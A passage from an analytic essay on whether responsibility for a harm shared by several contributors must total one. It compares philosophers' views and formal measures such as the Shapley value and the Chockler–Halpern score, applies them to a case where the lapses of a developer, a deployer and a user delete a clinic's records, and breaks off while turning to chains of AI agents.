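- **Hardy Victim.** A and B both shoot Victim, who is unusually tough and dies only because two bullets strike. Neither assassin knew this.

Two Assassins is structured like pattern (b) in the records case, and Hardy Victim like pattern (a). A acts the same way in all three.

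The principle behind the argument is one that Kaiserman calls Individualism: facts about a person, an outcome and the relations between them fully ground how responsible the person is for the outcome. "Ground" means that those facts make it the case, with nothing further needed. With Individualism as its first premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. Facts about A, Victim's death and the relations between them settle how responsible A is for the death.
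2. The relations that matter are the causal, agential and epistemic connections between A and the death.
3. All three connections are as strong in Two Assassins as in One Assassin.
4. In One Assassin, A is fully responsible.
5. So A is fully responsible in Two Assassins as well, and the same reasoning applies to B.

If both are fully responsible, their degrees total two and the sum-to-one claim is false.

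Under individualism, other people can change how responsible somebody is, but only by changing that person's own connection to the outcome. Suppose B slips A a drug that makes A uncontrollably violent, and A injures somebody. A is not responsible because B's drug took away A's control. A would be equally excused if A had swallowed the drug by accident.

Anyone who believes in a fixed total will reject premise 1. A company's market share falls when a rival sells more, even if its own sales stay the same, and responsibility might be relative in the same way. So the argument needs independent support for Individualism, and two variations on Hardy Victim provide it. Suppose B reasonably believed that the gun held blanks, so B is not responsible for the death. Or suppose there was no B, and a second gun fell off a shelf and fired at Victim as A pulled the trigger. Kaiserman thinks neither change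 affects how responsible A is.

A fixed-sum model gives a stranger result, in which A's responsibility depends on what B believed about B's own gun. If both assassins meant to kill and their shots contributed equally, A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If B thought their own gun held blanks, A is the only responsible person left, so A's degree doubles to 1. A fixed-sum theorist could keep A's degree at 1/2 by letting the degrees total at most one, with nobody holding the rest. But that gives up the claim that the responsible people's degrees always total one. The rainstorm in the drunk driver's crash raises the same difficulty.

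Premise 3 is also open to challenge, because it assumes that A's causal connection to the death is just as strong when the death would have happened anyway. Kaiserman thinks it is, since A's shot was sufficient for the death in both cases and B's shot merely caused the death a second time, so A and B each have their own pie. Someone who thinks that causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens will not accept this.

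### Where Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree

Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree about Two Assassins but disagree about Hardy Victim. Zimmerman holds that A is as responsible in Hardy Victim as in One Assassin, while Kaiserman holds that A is less responsible because A's shot only contributed to causing the death.

Zimmerman pointed out that a shot kills only if other conditions hold. Even in One Assassin, the death requires that nothing stands between A and Victim, that Victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest, and that the laws of physics hold. Hardy Victim adds one more condition, B's shot. Zimmerman saw no reason why this condition should reduce A's responsibility when the others do not.

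Kaiserman replies that the absence of a vest is a background condition, whereas B's shot is a cause. If we hold fixed whatever is normal, including the missing vest and the laws of physics, A's shot was sufficient in One Assassin but not in Hardy Victim.

The reply is plausible for assassins, but "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and these can differ. Suppose most developers skip tests on old file formats. If we hold the developer's skipped test fixed as an ordinary feature of the industry in pattern (a), where all three lapses were needed, only the deployer's and the user's lapses remain as causes, and both parties become more responsible because carelessness is common among developers. We can avoid this by treating the skipped test as a cause because it was improper, but then we need to know what each party ought to have done before we can say what caused the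 loss.

Their disagreement is also limited to responsibility for the death, as distinct from blameworthiness. Both assassins in Hardy Victim presumably thought one bullet would be enough. Kaiserman allows that A may deserve as much blame there as in One Assassin.

### Measuring a contribution to one causing

If joint causation lowers each person's responsibility, we need to know by how much. *Cause and Context* (Kaiserman 2016) develops the measure that gave the drunk driver 0.82 and the rainstorm 0.18.

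The measure rests on a claim about what contributing means. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together, though neither surrounds it alone. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she can contribute more to surrounding it by having longer arms. Kaiserman thinks causing works the same way. An event either causes a crash or it doesn't, but several events can cause a crash together, and some can contribute more than others.

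Some events collectively cause an effect only if, given the background, they were sufficient for it together and no smaller selection of them was. Call each such set a causing. For a causing of effect E by events C₁ to Cₙ, the contribution of Cᵢ is

P(E | Cᵢ) / [P(E | C₁) + P(E | C₂) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

P(E | Cᵢ) is the probability of the effect given the event and the background facts. It measures how close the event came to being enough to produce the effect by itself. As in the car crash, the contributions to any single instance of causation add up to one.

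His main example is a committee of four that votes unanimously to keep a factory's old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the others have one each, so a majority is three of the five votes. The chair and any one ordinary member were enough to carry the motion, as were the three ordinary members without the chair, so the injury had four causings. If each person independently had an even chance of voting in favour, the probability of the injury was 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given a particular ordinary member's vote. In a causing by the chair and one member, the chair's contribution is 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625) ≈ 0.58 and the member's is 0.42. In the causing by the three ordinary members, each contributes 1/3.

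The contributions to each causing add up to one, so across all four causings they add up to four. Kaiserman compares this to two fences that cross each other around one tree, so that a single plank can help both fences surround the tree.

Pattern (c) of the records case, where the developer's lapse needed one of the other two, works in the same way. Suppose each lapse independently had a 50% chance of happening. The probability of the deletion is then 0.75 given the developer's lapse and 0.5 given either of the others. The developer's and deployer's lapses form one causing, with contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The developer's and user's lapses form another, with the same contributions. The Shapley value gave the developer 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, and its shares must total one.

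Kaiserman's measure gives the developer two figures of 0.6 but includes no rule for combining them into a single degree of responsibility. We can't add them, since 1.2 is more than full responsibility. If we take each party's largest contribution instead, the degrees are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which total 1.4.

Plain conditional probabilities can also be misleading. If members of a committee tend to vote yes when they are cheerful, and one is cheerful in winter and the rest in summer, that member's yes vote is evidence that it is winter, when the others tend to vote no. The vote therefore seems to contribute less than anybody else's. To correct for this, Kaiserman replaces the probability of the effect given the vote with the probability of the effect if somebody intervened from outside to produce the vote. An investigator of the records case would need the same correction if, for example, a holiday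 rush had made several of the lapses more likely.

As the committee grows, every contribution to a single causing shrinks towards zero. Adding two ordinary members, for example, reduces the chair's contribution to a causing with two ordinary members from 0.58 to about 0.39. (Kaiserman gives 0.34, but counting the possible votes gives the higher figure.)

When several acts were all needed, then, their causal contributions again divide a total of one, and each extra necessary cause makes the others' contributions smaller. Kaiserman denies that this conflicts with Individualism. On his account, A's degree is lower because A's shot needed another cause, and a gun falling off a shelf would lower it just as much. That is right, but we can't calculate A's contribution without a probability for B's shot, so the relation between A and the death is partly a comparison with whatever else caused it.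 Individualism holds only if we count such comparisons as facts about that relation.

### Bernstein's puzzle about the two victims

Bernstein asks whether the assassins in Hardy Victim are more, less or equally responsible compared with those in Two Assassins. She rejects "equally" because of a principle she calls Proportionality, that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. If the causal contributions differ between the cases, the degrees of responsibility must differ too.

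Proportionality leads to a kind of moral luck, meaning that things outside people's control affect how responsible they are. An assassin's responsibility would depend on how tough Victim is, which the assassin can't control. In the records case, the three parties' responsibility would depend on the deletion rule in somebody else's storage software.

Proportionality doesn't settle whether the assassins contribute more in Two Assassins or in Hardy Victim, and Bernstein finds that the answer depends on what causation is. On a productive theory, causes bring about effects by transferring something to them, such as energy. Each bullet delivers enough to kill in Two Assassins but only part of what is needed in Hardy Victim, so the assassins in Two Assassins contribute more. A counterfactual theory uses the but-for test instead. Either assassin in Hardy Victim could have saved Victim by not firing,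 but neither assassin in Two Assassins could have, so the assassins in Hardy Victim contribute more.

Bernstein strengthens the counterfactual case with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. Four press and one refuses, so the weapon doesn't launch. We regard that soldier as having saved the children single-handedly. If one soldier's refusal can save them single-handedly, it is odd to say that the same soldier's pressing would have been only a fifth of a cause.

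| Each assassin's responsibility according to | One Assassin | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Zimmerman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 | 1 | Less than 1 (1/2 if the shots contribute equally) |
| Counterfactual reading of Proportionality | 1 | Less than in Hardy Victim | More than in Two Assassins |

Bernstein argues that no leading theory of causation gives the right degrees of causation, and she doesn't choose between them. Suppose launching a weapon takes two button-presses, and one soldier presses with a finger while the other dances on the button. The dancer transfers more energy but doesn't seem any more responsible. A simple counterfactual test can't rank the soldiers, because the launch depended on both. Omissions are even harder for a productive theory to handle, since an omission like the developer's skipped test transfers no energy.

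This weakens Kaiserman's argument as well as the fixed-sum model. The judgment that both people in Two Assassins are fully responsible fits the productive picture best, and someone who prefers the counterfactual picture has a reason to reject premise 3. Kaiserman accuses the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern of the pie mistake over their counterfactual score, which ranks the cases the other way. But someone can rank them that way without treating responsibility as a pie, by holding that avoidable deaths matter more to responsibility than unavoidable ones.

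### Causing part of an outcome and partly causing it

Bernstein presents Proportionality as a more precise version of the idea that we are responsible only for what we cause. She reasons that if this idea is right, a person should be responsible only for the part or proportion of an outcome that they cause. Kiener objects that this confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome.

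Some outcomes have parts. In an example of Kaiserman's, two companies break their contracts with the same person, one worth £100 and the other £400, and each company causes a separate part of the £500 loss. Victim's death in Hardy Victim has no such parts, so the assassins can't each have caused half of it. If people were responsible only for the parts they caused, each assassin would be responsible for a bullet wound and neither for the death. Kiener concludes that each is responsible for the entire death. Kaiserman drew the same distinction in 2016, but suspected that writers who talk of parts mean something subtler.

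Whether the loss in the records case can be divided depends on how the files were erased. If the deployer's mistyped period had erased the clinic's invoices and the user's approval had separately erased its payroll files, each would have caused part of the loss, and they could split the $90,000 according to the cost of each set of files. In pattern (a), all three lapses helped to erase every file, so the loss can't be divided by assigning some files to each party.

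Kiener's objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the fixed-sum model. Being responsible for the whole death doesn't settle how responsible someone is for it, so two assassins could each be responsible for the whole death to degree 1/2. Kiener keeps Proportionality as a claim about degrees and supports it with Individualism. Fully causing an outcome and contributing to it are different relations, so they can ground different degrees of responsibility. Bernstein left open which relation grounds the higher degree, and that question remains unanswered.

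### Small contributions to large harms

Bernstein also describes a case that seems to favour dilution. A hundred assassins each press a button that would, on its own, launch a fatal missile at Victim. Many people feel that the sheer number of assassins makes each less responsible.

Part of that feeling may come from the thought that Victim would have died anyway. *Who Is Responsible* replies that this is true of every participant, so if it cleared one it would clear them all, and a gang could escape blame for any murder by recruiting one more member than it needed. A fixed-sum model doesn't clear everybody, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Two assassins with a lethal button each could each cut their responsibility from 1/2 to 1/100 by inviting 98 others to press buttons too. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has suggested another explanation for the feeling, a psychological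 effect that makes responsibility seem to shrink in cases where it doesn't.

Neither reply covers contributions that are small in themselves. Suppose the missile launches only if a thousand people press a button. Zimmerman would hold each of them fully responsible for the death, which sounds harsh for a thousandth of the cause. Kaiserman's measure gives each a contribution of 1/1,000 if the presses were equally likely to be enough. That is less harsh, but it implies that a large enough organisation could do something terrible without any member being noticeably responsible.

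Zimmerman's verdict sounds less harsh if we distinguish responsibility from blameworthiness. A person can be fully responsible for a death and deserve only mild blame, if what they did was a minor lapse. But the verdict then gives us very little information. A committee chair with two votes and a member with one are responsible to the same degree, so anyone who wants to rank the thousand has to look at their duties and motives instead.

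Kiener's answer is about answerability, and a person is either answerable or not. Anyone who contributed to a harm, however slightly, and was obliged to guard against that kind of harm owes the victims an explanation if they ask for one. A higher degree of responsibility can strengthen the obligation to explain, or give the victims a reason to approach that person first. This seems right about the clinic, which could reasonably question the bookkeeper in all three patterns, and it holds whether or not the degrees add up to one. But it doesn't settle the degrees themselves, which Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about.

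### Does the total grow without limit?

If a hundred assassins are each fully responsible for the same death, their degrees of responsibility add up to 100 rather than 1. That can look like a mistake, since there is only one death.

According to Individualism, the total of 100 doesn't measure anything, because each degree of responsibility describes only one person's relation to the death. Similarly, if three witnesses each see the whole of a car crash, they haven't seen three crashes, and it doesn't follow that each saw only a third of one. We can still compare the degrees and say that one person is more responsible than another.

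The worry is more serious for what people do with blame, such as imprisonment and public shaming, because a hundred prison sentences cause a hundred times as much suffering as one. Someone who wants to limit what a group suffers for a single death can limit the punishment without reducing anyone's responsibility. A court could give a hundred assassins shorter sentences than a lone one, to spare their families or save prison places, and still hold each of them fully responsible for the death. If the limit instead worked by reducing responsibility, then when the police found a second assassin who fired a fatal shot, the first would become half as responsible and entitled to a shorter sentence, even though nothing new had come to light about what the first one did.

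## Scores that need not add up, and why no measure meets every aim

Computer scientists, like some philosophers, have given up the fixed total. Several of their formulas score each contributor separately, according to how much the outcome depended on what that contributor did, so the scores need not add up to one.

### How many changes away

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start from a weakness of the but-for test. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six majority voters could have changed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, so the test counts no single vote as a cause of the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also ask what would have happened if some of the other votes had been different. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the other candidate, the count would have been 6–5 and each of the six remaining votes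 would have been critical, meaning that changing it would have changed the result.

They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the act to become critical. An act that did not cause the outcome gets 0. Each majority voter gets 1 in the 6–5 election, where N is 0, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where N is 5. In a 1001–0 election each voter would get 1/501. The scores total 6 in the narrow election and 11/6, or about 1.8, in the unanimous one.

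The totals also vary in the records case:

| Pattern | Developer | Deployer | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All three needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (b) Any one enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (c) Developer plus one | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

In pattern (a), care by any one party would have saved the records, so N is 0 for each party. In pattern (b), two parties would have had to be careful before the third party's care could make a difference. In pattern (c), one change, the user reading the list, would make the deployer's lapse critical.

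A score of this kind is useful to engineers. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since a component scores 1 when its failure alone would change the result. If three components each score 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

The number of contributors affects the score in only some patterns. In pattern (a), the bookkeeper scores 1 whether two or twenty other lapses were necessary. In pattern (b), the bookkeeper scores 1/3 with three careless parties and 1/10 with ten, the same as under the Shapley value. So the scores have no fixed total, but a person's score still falls when others independently do enough to cause the same harm.

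Timing also affects the scores. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Billy gets 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy gets 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows a contingency in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Similarly, if the storage software in pattern (b) reads the retention period first and erases the files before it reads the other two signals, the bookkeeper's score drops from 1/3 to 0.

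Baier and colleagues reject this treatment of Suzy and Billy and hold the two equally responsible. They compare the pair to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other. They write that we would hold both assassins responsible even if one bullet arrives first. The comparison is convincing about how much blame the assassins deserve, but less so about responsibility for the death, because the second bullet may have had no part in it.

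The basic formula also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. To make the first person more responsible, they propose replacing the count of changes with weights, so that a person's score is their own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other changes. But the porch would have held either load alone, so both people were critical and both score 1, with or without weights. Chockler and Halpern give each of them 1/2, which doesn't follow from their formula. The weights would matter if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, because either load would then be enough to collapse it, and the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

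Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect before acting, given what they believed or should have believed. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten are to blame to degree 1/10.

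We can do the same for the bookkeeper, who knew nothing about the deletion rule. Suppose the bookkeeper should have thought the three rules equally likely and, for simplicity, should have expected both companies to be careless. The bookkeeper's degree of blame is then (1 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3, or about 0.61, whichever rule was in force. This fits the view that approving an unread list deserves the same blame in all three patterns.

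### The charge of the pie fallacy

Kaiserman calls the mistake that Zimmerman described the "pie fallacy", and thinks that Chockler and Halpern make it. The evidence is a remark near the end of their article. Someone who votes for the winner in a 100–99 election gets a score of 1, and so does the only voter in a 1–0 election, but Chockler and Halpern accept that the first voter may still feel that their responsibility is "more diffuse". Both votes were critical, so that can't explain the feeling. The obvious difference is that 99 other people voted the same way as the first voter. Kaiserman suspects that the same feeling makes it seem plausible that voters are less responsible for a unanimous result than for a narrow one.

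The formula doesn't make the mistake of treating responsibility as a pie, since all three people in pattern (a) score 1. It also counts changes of any kind, whether or not a responsible person was involved. If two power surges, each enough to erase the files, replaced the developer's and deployer's lapses in pattern (b), the bookkeeper would still score 1/3. Kaiserman makes the same point to defend his own measure, on which a second gun that goes off by itself on a shelf reduces an assassin's responsibility as much as a second assassin would. If this defence works for Kaiserman's measure, it also works for the formula here.

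Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their score, and that their definitions leave out intentions, which moral judgments have to consider. They also cite a principle of American tort law under which a defendant's responsibility does not fall just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. This principle contradicts their result for overdetermination.

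Kaiserman's charge is more damaging to the planned refinement. Halpern was working on a definition based on the Shapley value to distinguish the 100–99 voter from the 1–0 voter. If only the winning voters are included, that formula gives 1 to the single voter and 1/100 to each of the hundred, so it divides a fixed total.

Only the complaint about dilution in pattern (b) remains from the charge. But someone who thinks responsibility depends on whether a harm was avoidable may accept that dilution, because each extra lapse made the loss harder to avoid.

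### Removing one contributor at a time

A simpler score is the marginal contribution, the harm that would have disappeared if one contributor had behaved properly and everyone else had acted as they did. With v(N) for the harm that all the contributors caused, contributor *i* gets

v(N) − v(N without *i*)

This expresses the but-for test as a number. In the records case, the developer, deployer and user each score 1 in pattern (a) and 0 in pattern (b). In pattern (c), the developer scores 1 and the other two score 0. The totals for the three patterns are 3, 0 and 1.

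The zeros in pattern (b) are hard to accept because three parties were careless and none of them gets any blame. A company that would have scored 1 alone scores 0 if a second company is equally careless. In *Dimensions of Power*, a survey of such measures, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) treat the all-zero result as the failure of a principle they call success, which requires at least one contributor to get a nonzero score whenever there is something to explain. They also use a case with the same structure as pattern (a) to show that marginal contributions can add up to more than the total.

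The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed to measure voting power, avoids the zeros because it covers more than one situation. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a contributor adds to every possible group of the others, but it weights every group equally. With three contributors, each could join four groups: nobody, either of the others alone, or both.

In pattern (a), the bookkeeper's lapse makes a difference only if both others have lapsed, and in pattern (b) only if neither has. Each party's score is 1/4 in both patterns, so each total is 3/4. In pattern (c), the developer's lapse makes a difference in three of the four groups and each other party's in one, so the scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which total 5/4. Like the Shapley value, the index therefore can't distinguish pattern (a) from pattern (b), and its total can be too low or too high for dividing a bill.

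### How better behaviour can lead to more blame

These measures fail in different ways. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no measure, however clever, can have one attractive combination of properties. They study agents that work towards a common goal over several steps. The amount to explain is the gap between the best expected result the agents could have achieved together and the expected result of their actual behaviour. In the records case, this gap is the avoidable loss of $90,000.

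| Property | What it requires | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to exactly the avoidable loss | Yes | No | No |
| Validity | The scores never add up to more than the avoidable loss | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry | Two agents get equal scores if they could have reduced the loss equally in every combination with others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
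| Invariance | An agent gets 0 if it could not have reduced the loss further in any combination with others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent's score does not rise if it changes its behaviour, the others do not, and the result is at least as good | No | Yes | No |

They prove in Proposition 3 that no method can have efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Their proof is a single example with two agents who have three options each. We can restate the example in money, at $10,000 per unit of reward.

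Suppose a developer and a deployer can each do nothing, make a partial backup of a client's files, or make a full backup. If neither does anything, the client loses $20,000. A full backup prevents the whole loss. A partial backup by either company prevents only $9,000 of it and locks the storage, so the other company's full backup no longer works.

| | Deployer does nothing | Deployer makes partial backup | Deployer makes full backup |
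|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer does nothing** | $20,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| **Developer makes partial backup** | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| **Developer makes full backup** | $0 | $11,000 | $0 |

If neither company acts, either could have prevented the entire loss. Symmetry requires their scores to be equal, and efficiency requires the scores to total $20,000, so each company gets $10,000.

If the developer makes a partial backup while the deployer still does nothing, the loss falls to $11,000. The deployer could not have reduced this loss, either by itself or by adding to what the developer could have done alone. The deployer gets 0 by invariance, so the developer gets the whole $11,000 by efficiency. The backup saves the client $9,000 but raises the developer's score by $1,000, which violates performance monotonicity.

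The contradiction remains even without symmetry. If the developer is assigned $11,000 after making the partial backup, performance monotonicity requires that it was assigned at least $11,000 when neither company acted. The table is the same with the companies swapped, so the deployer must also have been assigned at least $11,000. Together, their shares come to at least $22,000 for a loss of $20,000. A court therefore can't avoid the contradiction by giving the companies unequal weights. It has to give up efficiency, invariance or performance monotonicity.

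A measure can satisfy any two of those three properties. The Shapley value violates performance monotonicity. Marginal contribution violates efficiency, since it charges both companies $20,000 when neither acts. Under an equal split of the loss, the shares always add up and everyone's share falls when anyone does better, but the split violates invariance because it charges people who could have done nothing to help.

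How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. If they set what companies pay, a company that knows it will owe $10,000 for doing nothing and $11,000 for a partial backup has a reason to do nothing. Performance monotonicity is less obvious as a claim about blame. The developer's partial backup reduced the loss, but it also took away the deployer's power to prevent the rest. A company that makes itself the only one able to prevent a loss can't easily complain about bearing all of it. People who already reject fixed totals for moral responsibility don't have to give anything up whether or not performance monotonicity holds for blame, because they never accepted efficiency.

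### A compromise that leaves some blame unassigned

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method called average participation, which weakens both efficiency and performance monotonicity. It works as follows:

1. For every group of agents, calculate how much the group could have reduced the loss by doing its best while everybody else behaved as they did.
2. Divide that amount equally among the group's pivotal members, meaning those who could have made a difference in at least one combination.
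3. Add up what each agent receives across all groups and divide by the number of groups, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* agents.

The scores add up to the average amount that a group could have saved, which is never more than the avoidable loss and is often less. Performance monotonicity holds as long as the change in behaviour doesn't alter which agents are pivotal. That guarantee doesn't cover the backup example, because the partial backup stops the deployer from being pivotal, but the method happens to give a sensible answer there. The developer's score falls from $10,000 to about $7,333, the deployer's score is zero, and nobody is charged the remaining $3,667.

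The gap can be much larger. In pattern (a), any of the seven groups could have saved the records, so each party scores 1/3 and the total is 1. In pattern (c), five of the seven could have, so the developer scores 1/3 and the others 4/21 each, for a total of 5/7. In pattern (b), only all three parties together could have saved the records. Each scores 1/21, or about $4,286, and the clinic would bear about $77,143 of its loss. With ten careless parties in this pattern, the total would be 1/1,023. A measure can't be a good guide to compensation if its scores nearly vanish when many people are each careless enough to cause a disaster alone. It also dilutes individual responsibility far more than the Shapley value does, though it may prevent excessive blame.

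### Two simulations

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two simulated environments. In the first, two agents control one figure on a grid of 64 squares, some of which carry a heavy penalty. The first agent chooses the moves, sometimes badly, and the second can override them for a small penalty. The second agent uses a model of the first agent's behavior to plan when to override. The researchers varied the model's accuracy, and the second agent performed best when the model was correct.

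A method that rewards good performance should therefore give the second agent its lowest blame score when its model is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation did so. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, the second agent could instead get less blame by planning with a wrong model and performing worse. This case is more natural than the backup example, which suggests that the conflict isn't limited to one carefully chosen table of rewards.

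The second environment tests coordination between agents. Four agents move through a graph, choosing the upper or lower level at each step, and all of them always choose the upper one. The system earns a reward if enough agents choose the lower level and a penalty otherwise. The environment has four versions, in which at least one, two, three or four agents must switch to the lower level. The one-agent version resembles pattern (a), because any agent could have earned the reward by switching alone, while the four-agent version resembles pattern (b), because all four would have had to switch.

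The Shapley value assigned exactly the avoidable loss in every version. When a change by one agent was enough, marginal contribution assigned too much because it assigned the whole loss to each of the four agents. When at least two had to change, marginal contribution assigned nothing to anyone, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation never assigned too much, but its total shrank as the task required more coordination. Its totals, calculated from the experiment's weights and thresholds, are 100, 33, 13 and 7 per cent of the avoidable loss.

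The researchers also asked what to do when investigators are unsure how the agents behaved, for example because the logs of an accident are incomplete. They propose a rule called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this rule, investigators who are uncertain must never assign an agent more blame than they would with full information. One way to follow it is to give each agent the lowest score that fits the evidence.

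In the simulations, using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, increasingly so as uncertainty grew. The cautious version of the Shapley value never gave an agent too much, but the total blame it assigned shrank as uncertainty grew. So even someone who believes blame should add up to a fixed total has a reason to accept scores that fall short of it when the evidence is poor.

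None of these methods accounts for whether anyone broke a rule. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, one driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash that follows, while another obeys the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on results assigns more blame to the second driver. The researchers regard their scores as a complement to judgments about duties, and conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

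### Later work

Research from 2026 has mostly chosen among these properties without removing the conflict. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the total fixed and uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event among the agents' individual actions. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares marginal contribution, which it calls "leave-one-out", with the Shapley value and two of its variants in experiments on multi-agent systems. One variant, the Owen value, takes into account groups of agents defined in advance. Naudot and colleagues show that it satisfies efficiency but not symmetry. Giving up symmetry does not by itself resolve the conflict in the backup example.

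Mu and Najib, whose measure divided the avoidable risk of a car crash, prove a property that they also call monotonicity, but theirs compares outcomes, not behaviour. An agent's degree of responsibility for a crash within two time steps can't be lower than its degree for a crash in the next time step. An agent's degree can still rise when it behaves better. The backup example shows this if its losses of $20,000, $11,000 and $0 become probabilities of 1, 0.55 and 0 that the client loses everything. The developer's partial backup then lowers the probability of the loss from 1 to 0.55 but raises the developer's degree from 0.5 to 0.55.

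### The totals side by side

The table compares these measures with the views of Zimmerman and Kaiserman. Kaiserman's row uses each party's largest contribution to a causing and again gives each lapse an independent 50% chance of happening.

| Measure or view | Total in (a), all three needed | Total in (b), any one enough | Total in (c), developer plus one | User's own score in (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
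| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1/4 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Marginal contribution | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/21 |
| Zimmerman | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern's total for pattern (a) is the same as Kaiserman's for pattern (b), and vice versa, because their score is highest when an act was necessary for the harm and his is highest when it was sufficient. The scores in the last column range from 0 to 1, though all are for the same approval of the same unread list. Converting each score to a percentage of its measure's total would hide this disagreement. In pattern (b), every measure would then give the user a third, except marginal contribution, where the calculation would be zero divided by zero.

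## Chains of developers, deployers, users and AI agents

In the records case, the three lapses contributed in parallel to one deletion rule. Many AI systems instead work as a chain. For example, a user instructs an AI agent, which divides up the job and instructs a second agent, which causes the harm. People near the start of such a chain often argue that their responsibility passed to whoever came later. That argument is easiest to make if the total amount of responsibility is fixed.

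### When somebody else relights the fuse

Lawyers have long held that a later person's act can reduce an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. Kaiserman tests the idea with three versions of a bombing:

- **Bomb.** A plants a bomb outside Victim's house and lights the fuse. The bomb kills Victim.
- **Bomb (Intervening Agent).** A's fuse fizzles out. B, another enemy of Victim, happens to walk past and relights it, and the bomb kills Victim.
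- **Bomb (Lightning).** A's fuse fizzles out, lightning relights it, and the bomb kills Victim.

A seems less responsible when B relights the fuse than when A's own fuse burns down. But A also seems less responsible when lightning relights it. Lightning can't be responsible for anything, so A's degree of responsibility must fall for some reason other than B's being responsible too. A fixed-sum model conflicts with these judgments because it must lower A's degree when B relights the fuse but not when lightning does. In the lightning case, A is the only responsible person and must have a degree of 1, as in Bomb.

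Zimmerman suggested that A is less responsible because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman replies that Victim's death was just as foreseeable in all three cases. A could not have foreseen how it would happen, but someone who shoots a person with a gun with an unfamiliar mechanism is no less responsible for the death. Kaiserman's own explanation is causal. In Bomb, lighting the fuse was enough to kill Victim. In the other two cases the fuse went out, so lighting it was not enough and A only contributed to the death.

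Whether an act causes harm always depends on later events, however, and Kaiserman again takes the normal or proper ones for granted. Suppose A drives recklessly and a terrified passenger jumps out and breaks a leg. If the passenger had no reasonable alternative, we treat A's driving as sufficient for the injury and hold A fully responsible, although the passenger chose to jump. Responsibility is harder to agree on when a victim dies of minor injuries after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds, because people disagree about whether the refusal was proper.

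### Coercion and hypnosis

The person at the end of a chain may also claim to be less responsible because somebody else made them act. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for ten people, and B pulls a switch that diverts it onto a track where it kills only one person, Victim. In what Kaiserman calls moral coercion, A wanted Victim dead and sent the trolley towards the ten, knowing what B would do. In direct manipulation, A has hypnotised B and forces B to pull the switch, though B would have pulled it anyway.

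Kaiserman rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that coercion shifts responsibility from B to A, because B responds to the same reason in the same way whether A or an accident set the trolley rolling. B is responsible for Victim's death in both cases, and A's full responsibility for the plot doesn't reduce B's responsibility. B may not deserve blame, though, since B may have done the right thing. One could also argue from this comparison that B is responsible in neither case, but then nobody would be responsible for Victim's death after an accidental runaway, even though B knowingly sent the trolley towards Victim.

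If A makes B act by hypnosis alone, B is not responsible, because B did not act for any reason. In intermediate cases, a moral reason and a hypnotic suggestion are each too weak to move B but are enough together. The more the suggestion contributes, the less B acts on reasons, so A's degree of responsibility rises as B's falls. On Kaiserman's account, B is less responsible because reasons played a smaller part in B's act, and it makes no difference that A supplied the rest. The two degrees are therefore not shares of a fixed total, even though they move in opposite directions.

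### A user and two AI agents

Suppose the bookkeeper instructs a planning agent, which instructs a filing agent, which erases the clinic's records. We can work backwards from the loss. The filing agent's command was enough to erase the records. The planning agent's instruction was also enough if the filing agent responded to it normally, and the bookkeeper's instruction was enough if the planning agent responded normally too.

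| What the bookkeeper asked for | What the agents did | The bookkeeper's causal role |
|---|---|---|
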